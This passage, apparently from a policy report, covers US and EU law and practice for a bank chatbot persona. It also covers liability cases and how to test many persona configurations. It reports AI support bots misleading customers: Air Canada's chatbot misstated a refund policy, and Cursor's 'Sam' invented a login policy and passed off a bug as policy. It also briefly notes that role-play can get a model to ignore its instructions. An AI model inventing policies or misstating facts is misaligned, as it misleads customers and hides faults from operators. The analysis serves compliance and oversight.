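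Before SB 243 passed, Crowell's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* advised companies to consider limiting what their chatbots can do, or documenting customer service as the main purpose. Limiting the chatbot seems the better protection, because the exclusion concerns how people use the bot, while a document records what the bank intended. The bank should still make an exception for emergencies, so that a customer who mentions suicide gets a crisis line instead of a reply that Maya can discuss only banking.

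New York's existing law is more precise about memory. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion simulates a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

- retaining information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction and keep the user engaged
- asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt
- sustaining a dialogue about personal matters

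A system that lacks any one of these falls outside the definition, so Maya could remember customers without counting as a companion if it never asked unprompted questions about their feelings. The law also excludes systems that a business uses only for customer service.

An AI companion in New York must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the notice must come at the beginning of an interaction (though not necessarily more than once a day) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

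### New York's limits on memory and character

New York's newer law, S9051B (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026), regulates the persona as well as the notice. The newsletter article *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Despite its title, the law applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, not only to companion apps.

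The law lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature. A company can offer these only to users it has established, using an approved method, aren't minors. Several are ordinary parts of a persona. For all other users, the assistant may not suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. It also may not imply a personal or professional relationship, offer personal opinions, or flatter the user.

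A first name is probably still allowed, because a name alone doesn't suggest any of these things. But if the law applied to Maya, Maya couldn't tell a 16-year-old customer that it was delighted to be his personal banker. The law would also forbid an obviously fictional life story if its character were human.

Another provision bars the assistant from using information about a user's health or "matters personal to the user" that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. If the teenager says he is anxious about exams, closes the chat and returns an hour later, Maya can't bring the exams up. An assistant that starts each session afresh would comply automatically.

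The law doesn't define "personal matters," and the phrase could cover more than small talk. A case file about a disputed payment to a clinic might reveal something about the customer's health. If the rule applied, the bank might have to pass the case to an employee or ask him to explain the problem again.

A customer-service assistant can be exempt from all these limits, but the exemption is narrower than California's. The bank must offer the assistant solely for customer service, and the assistant must be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". If Maya writes a poem about a cat when a customer asks for one, it doesn't qualify, even if such requests are rare.

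It isn't clear how strictly a court would interpret "unable". A bank can instruct Maya to discuss only banking, but users can sometimes use role-play to get a model to ignore its instructions. The bank could better claim that Maya is unable to discuss other subjects if a separate program checked each reply, though the program would probably miss a few off-topic ones.

The law also affects adults, because a company that wants to keep the restricted features has to establish each user's age. A bank usually knows its customers' dates of birth, but it would have to check whether its records satisfy the law. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

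Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State called the definition of a chatbot overly broad and said the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools. The flattery rule is one reason companies might worry. According to Popular AI, an earlier draft covered flattery that took priority over users' safety, but the final version has no such condition. It is not yet clear whether a chatbot would break the law by saying "that's a smart question."

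### Federal agencies and bank chatbots

*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), found that all ten of the country's largest commercial banks used chatbots, and that about 98 million people had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It observed that the chatbots sometimes have human names. Its examples of bank chatbots include Bank of America's Erica, which had handled more than a billion interactions by October 2022.

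The CFPB was more concerned about what happened after the greeting. Customers complained of wrong answers and of "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeated itself and offered no way to reach a person. One customer was told through a bank's chat service that a dispute would be opened, then found a week later that it hadn't been. The service couldn't provide a case number. The customer described dealing with three "agents", but the complaint doesn't make clear whether any was human.

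This research report is not a regulation, so it doesn't require a bank to disclose that Erica or Maya is an AI. It argues that existing consumer finance laws apply to chatbots just as they applied to the processes the chatbots replaced. A bank that fully discloses its assistant is an AI can therefore still break the law if the assistant fails to recognize a dispute.

The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive practices at most companies other than banks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it began investigating AI chatbots after reports that some had encouraged young people to harm themselves. Two US senators proposed a bill in 2025 that would make call-center agents disclose whether they are AI. In June 2026, California's Senate Judiciary Committee described federal efforts on customer service as unsuccessful so far.

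### Three greetings

The bank could introduce its assistant as "I'm Maya", "I'm Maya, your virtual assistant" or "I'm Maya, the bank's AI assistant". The table covers the case where Maya writes fluently and the chat window contains no other notice.

| Greeting | EU | California, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm Maya" | Not enough, because the customer learns only a name | Probably not enough, because a reasonable person could easily take Maya for an employee |
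| "I'm Maya, your virtual assistant" | Probably not enough, because "assistant" is ambiguous and "virtual" only partly clarifies it | Uncertain, because it depends on whether people would still be misled |
| "I'm Maya, the bank's AI assistant" | Enough for the opening notice, if customers can easily see and understand it | Probably enough |

Software can have a name, so "I'm Maya" isn't necessarily a claim to be human. The bank could lawfully use that introduction with a prominent notice above the chat, such as "You are talking to an AI". But if it adds a photograph of a smiling woman and gives no notice, a California prosecutor could argue that the bank has represented Maya as human, which the law forbids outright.

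"Virtual assistant" is the hardest to judge. Many people associate the phrase with software such as Siri, but it is also a job title for people who do office work remotely. The European Commission rejects generic references to an "assistant" but doesn't discuss "virtual assistant" specifically, so the bank could try to defend the phrase. It would gain very little, since replacing "virtual" with "AI" removes the doubt and shortens the greeting.

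In the EU, introducing Maya as "the bank's AI assistant" is enough only for the start of the chat. Maya would still need to remind customers that it is an AI during complaints and financial advice, and to answer truthfully when they ask what it is. In California, the bank could match the wording of the law more closely by adding "not a person". On the phone, Maya would have to make these disclosures aloud.

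If a customer renames Maya, the greeting still has to disclose that the assistant is an AI, so the software should change only the name, as in "I'm Gus, the bank's AI assistant". A greeting that refers to an earlier session needs the disclosure too. "Welcome back! How did the move go?" omits it. The bank could instead use "Welcome back. I'm Maya, the bank's AI assistant, and your case from Tuesday is still open. Type 'agent' to reach a person."

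## Who answers for what a persona says

Maya can mislead a customer who knows that it is an AI. If it promises to refund a fee and the bank's terms don't allow refunds, either the customer or the bank bears the loss. In the best-known case of this kind, the company had to pay.

### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied well within that time. But Air Canada's policy, which was on a page linked from the chatbot's reply, didn't cover completed trips.

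In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund, so Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on what it said.

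Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was on another page of the site. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust that page more than the chatbot, and shouldn't have to check one against the other.

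The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. By its reasoning, giving the chatbot a persona would not have changed who paid, because a chatbot with a name and a home town would still have been part of the airline's website.

### How far the ruling reaches

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. Hedley (2024), a legal scholar, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. National Magazine's *Bad chatbot* said the rules on AI and corporate liability probably wouldn't come from a small claims court.

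The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for tools they had programmed in advance. The step may be smaller than it looks, because a person may have written the chatbot's misleading reply. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody at the bank writes Maya's sentences, but a court could still find the bank careless for failing to test Maya or correct a known fault.

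Air Canada also argued that its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, protected it, but lost that argument because it never gave the tribunal the relevant part. A bank that produced a clear clause saying that Maya's answers aren't binding might do better, unless consumer law made the clause invalid.

The tribunal didn't have to consider a persona that the customer had helped to write, but a court might apply the requirement of reasonable reliance to one. A customer who renamed Maya "Gus" and asked for blunt replies did nothing to make a false promise more likely, so the bank should answer for such a promise as usual. If the customer told Gus to agree to every refund request, the bank could argue that nobody would reasonably rely on Gus's agreement. That argument would be weak if the assistant had become agreeable by adapting to the customer, who may not have known it was adapting.

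### "Sam" and the invented policy

The startup Anysphere makes Cursor, an AI tool for programmers. In April 2025, some users found that switching to another computer logged them out. When they wrote to customer support, "Sam" emailed back that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes an email that described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the policy didn't exist and Sam was a bot. The story spread quickly among programmers, and some users reportedly canceled their subscriptions.

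Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, apologized for the bot's mistake, and the company refunded the developer who had raised the issue, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. He didn't try Air Canada's argument. The logouts apparently came from a timing fault on slow connections, so Sam had presented a bug as a policy, and users who believed the explanation had no reason to keep reporting the bug.

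The human name probably made the harm worse, although an invented policy would have annoyed users under any signature, and some may have canceled only because they disliked the one-device rule. People who get a strange answer from a bot may suspect a mistake and ask again. When the answer seems to come from an employee named Sam, they are more likely to assume that Sam looked up the policy. The name also gave users another reason to be angry once they learned that Sam was a bot. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human".

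No comparison group received the same email from "AI support", so we can't tell how much the name mattered. Anysphere kept using AI for its first replies to support emails but began labeling them. A label removes the deception and may make people more skeptical, but it doesn't prevent the bot from inventing another policy.

### Whom an agent acts for

Moffatt and Cursor's users knew which company they had contacted. When an assistant acts as an agent and contacts people outside the company, it is less clear whom the assistant represents. Suppose Maya phones a restaurant and says, "Hello, it's Maya, about the payment on March 3." The manager can't tell whether Maya is a person, or whether Maya represents the bank, the customer or a fraudster. If the manager offers to refund half the bill and Maya accepts, it matters whether Maya accepted for the bank or for the customer.

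Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, providers have to design agents that disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, because people need to know who delegated the authority and who is accountable. The guidelines cover agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things. These agents should also identify themselves as AI to the person instructing them at key steps, such as when they need authorization or report back. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, it should instruct the agent to disclose that it is AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

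A persona's name doesn't show that the speaker is an AI or which company is responsible for it, because people and software share first names and any number of companies could name an assistant Maya. A name the customer chose, such as Gus, is even less informative because nobody at the restaurant would recognize it. The agent could instead say, "I'm an AI system calling for the bank about a payment that one of its customers has disputed."

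A fraudster's agent could use the same sentence, so the Commission also mentions credentials that others can verify, such as digital wallets that store proof of an agent's identity and authority. Some companies already use similar methods online. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that a website can check where they came from. It also describes a proposal from the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards. An agent would prove both who it is and what its user has authorized, instead of acting as though it were the user. A restaurant manager can't check a cryptographic signature over the phone, so Maya could give a case number and suggest calling the bank's published number.

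### One name for a changing system

When the bank gives Maya a new model or new instructions but keeps the name, even its own staff may not notice. Suppose a customer asks about a fee in March and Maya wrongly promises to waive it, then the bank replaces the model in April. When the customer complains in May, an employee asks Maya the same question, gets the correct answer and concludes that the customer misremembered. Air Canada's plan to update its chatbot could have caused the same confusion if Moffatt had not kept a screenshot.

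Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard way for banks to describe and test their AI agents. They define a deployment by its model and version, the software around the model and its configuration, its tools, its access rights, its operating environment, its accountable owner, and the time when all of these were in force. By that definition, Maya in March and Maya in May are two deployments, and a significant change between them can invalidate earlier test results. Hsu and colleagues warn that an agent can move outside its tested limits without anyone at the bank deciding it should.

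American banks have little specific guidance from their supervisors on this. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk and referred banks to their broader risk-management practices.

### What the bank should record

To deal with the complaint about the fee, the bank needs several records from the original conversation.

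| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Transcript, with times | Did Maya make the promise, and what had the customer asked? |
| Model version | Which model wrote the reply, and which other customers used it? |
| System prompt, including the customer's settings | Did the bank's instructions or the customer's choices encourage the promise? |
| Memory supplied to the model | Did a false note about the customer cause the mistake? |
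| Documents and tools used | Did Maya rely on an old list of fees? |

The transcript may be all the customer needs, since Moffatt won with a screenshot and no information about how the chatbot worked. The bank needs the other records to find the cause and identify other customers with the same problem. It should save what its software sent to the model, because this can differ from what the bank wrote, as it did when the agent named Paul lost its persona.

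Even a complete record may not let the bank reproduce the reply, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The bank could run the old version 1,000 times on the same input. If 40 replies contained the false promise, the mistake would be a recurring fault. This test works only while the old model is available, and developers regularly retire models.

Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs can attract attackers because they may contain sensitive information, so the bank has to protect them separately. They also describe an IBM proposal to secure each log entry cryptographically, which would make tampering evident. That would help customers trust the records even though the bank holds them and they might be used against it. The bank could also email every customer a copy of the transcript, so they wouldn't need to take a screenshot.

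### Identifiers for AI systems

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a way to connect such records to a particular conversation. Their ID combines a unique identifier with attributes, meaning any information that could be useful to people dealing with the system. The identifier refers to one "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session. They compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which links a particular plane to its maintenance history.

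The identifier has two parts:

system identifier : instance identifier

The first part of the ID is the same for every session on one system, and the second is unique to the session. A conversation with Maya in March might be "maya-v7:71845". Chan and colleagues say the system identifier should change when the underlying model changes, so a conversation in May might be "maya-v8:90112", though the customer still sees only Maya. They suggest keeping the original ID when a customer resumes an old chat.

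The customer could find the ID behind an icon in the chat window and quote it in a complaint. The employee would see that the promise came from version 7 and that asking version 8 about it would prove nothing. But the bank would have to decide which attributes to attach to the ID. Chan and colleagues list the system prompt and memory as possibilities, but their suggested starting set has only a system card (a description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents and links to related instances. The bank might keep the same system identifier when it changes only Maya's prompt, so it should give the prompt its own version number.

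Not everyone should see everything in the ID. A customer might see the identifier and model version, while a regulator could also read the prompt and stored memory. Chan and colleagues warn that criminals could misuse IDs and that the attached information could be wrong. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its original system card. Chan and colleagues advise against using an ID as the only evidence in an investigation, and recommend limited experiments at first. They think IDs are most justified where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people, both of which a bank's agent might do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could become part of existing duties to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

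Standards bodies have since taken up agent identity. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. Bengio and colleagues describe Chinese work on national standards for agents' identity codes. They recommend that companies verify an agent's credentials again whenever its model changes.

These standards mainly cover which agent is acting and what it may do. A credential could prove that Maya works for the bank and has permission to cancel a payment. It wouldn't record what Maya told the customer or what instructions Maya had at the time, so the bank would still need its own logs.

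### The cost of testing many personas

Records help after a mistake, but the bank would prefer to find faults before customers do. The choice of persona can greatly affect how much testing that takes. A menu slightly larger than ChatGPT's, with eight preset styles and four three-level settings, has 8 × 3⁴ = 648 configurations.

Suppose the bank wants to show that each configuration makes a false promise less than once in 1,000 conversations. It runs test conversations, or trials, and hopes to see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

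(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less when p is 0.001, which requires 2,995 trials without a failure. That is enough for a bank with one persona, but a bank that tests all 648 configurations separately needs about 1.94 million. If an employee took a minute to check each conversation, the single persona would take about 50 hours and the full set about 16 working years. Another model could do the checking, but the bank would have to measure how many failures that model missed.

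The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, resemble real conversations and have the same chance of failure, and that the checker catches every failure. Three thousand rewordings of one question about fees wouldn't meet these conditions. The calculation also assumes that no trial fails. With one failure, the bank would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. Even if every configuration failed only once in 10,000 conversations on average, about 168 of the 648 would probably fail at least once in their first 2,995 trials.

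The 95% also applies to each configuration separately. If all 648 had a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about 32 would still pass by luck. To keep the chance of any passing this way below 5%, the bank would need about 9,500 clean trials per configuration, or 6.1 million in total.

The bank can reduce the cost by making a weaker claim. The table gives the number of clean trials needed to support each of four claims with 95% confidence.

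| What fails less than once in 1,000 conversations | Clean trials in total |
|---|---|
| The service as a whole | About 3,000 |
| Each preset and each level of a setting, averaged over the other choices | About 24,000 |
| Each pair of choices, such as "Candid" with high warmth, averaged over the rest | About 72,000 |
| Each configuration | About 1.94 million |

For the first claim, the bank samples conversations in proportion to how often customers use each configuration. This takes little effort but can miss a serious fault in a rare configuration. A configuration that appears in 1 of every 2,000 conversations could fail every time while the service as a whole still met the target. A sample of 3,000 conversations would have a 22% chance of not including it.

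The second and third claims rely on configurations sharing settings. If the bank runs 37 trials of each configuration, every preset appears in 2,997 trials and every level of a setting in 7,992. With 111 trials of each configuration, every pair of choices appears in at least 2,997 trials. These trials are convincing evidence if settings affect the assistant separately or in pairs, but they could miss a fault that appears only when high warmth, short replies and a particular preset are combined.

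The bank can also put some protections outside the persona. Hsu and colleagues propose that a company test the controls of a shared platform once and apply the result to every agent on it. At the bank, a separate program could block any promise to waive a fee unless the account system had approved it. The bank would test that program thoroughly once, including with replies from unusual configurations, and then use it for both Maya and Gus. Such tests show that the controls contain the agent, but not that its answers are good. If someone found a way around the program, the bank could no longer rely on the test result for any of its personas.

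The figure of 3,000 for one persona leaves out memory. Once the bank adds stored notes to the prompt, the model receives different instructions and information for two customers who both use the standard Maya, so the bank has far more than one configuration to test. It could sample realistic customer profiles but couldn't test every one. A target of 1 in 1,000 may also be too lenient for a large bank. NatWest's Cora received 10.8 million queries in 2023, and at that volume the target would allow about 10,800 failures a year. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials, even for a single Maya with no memory.
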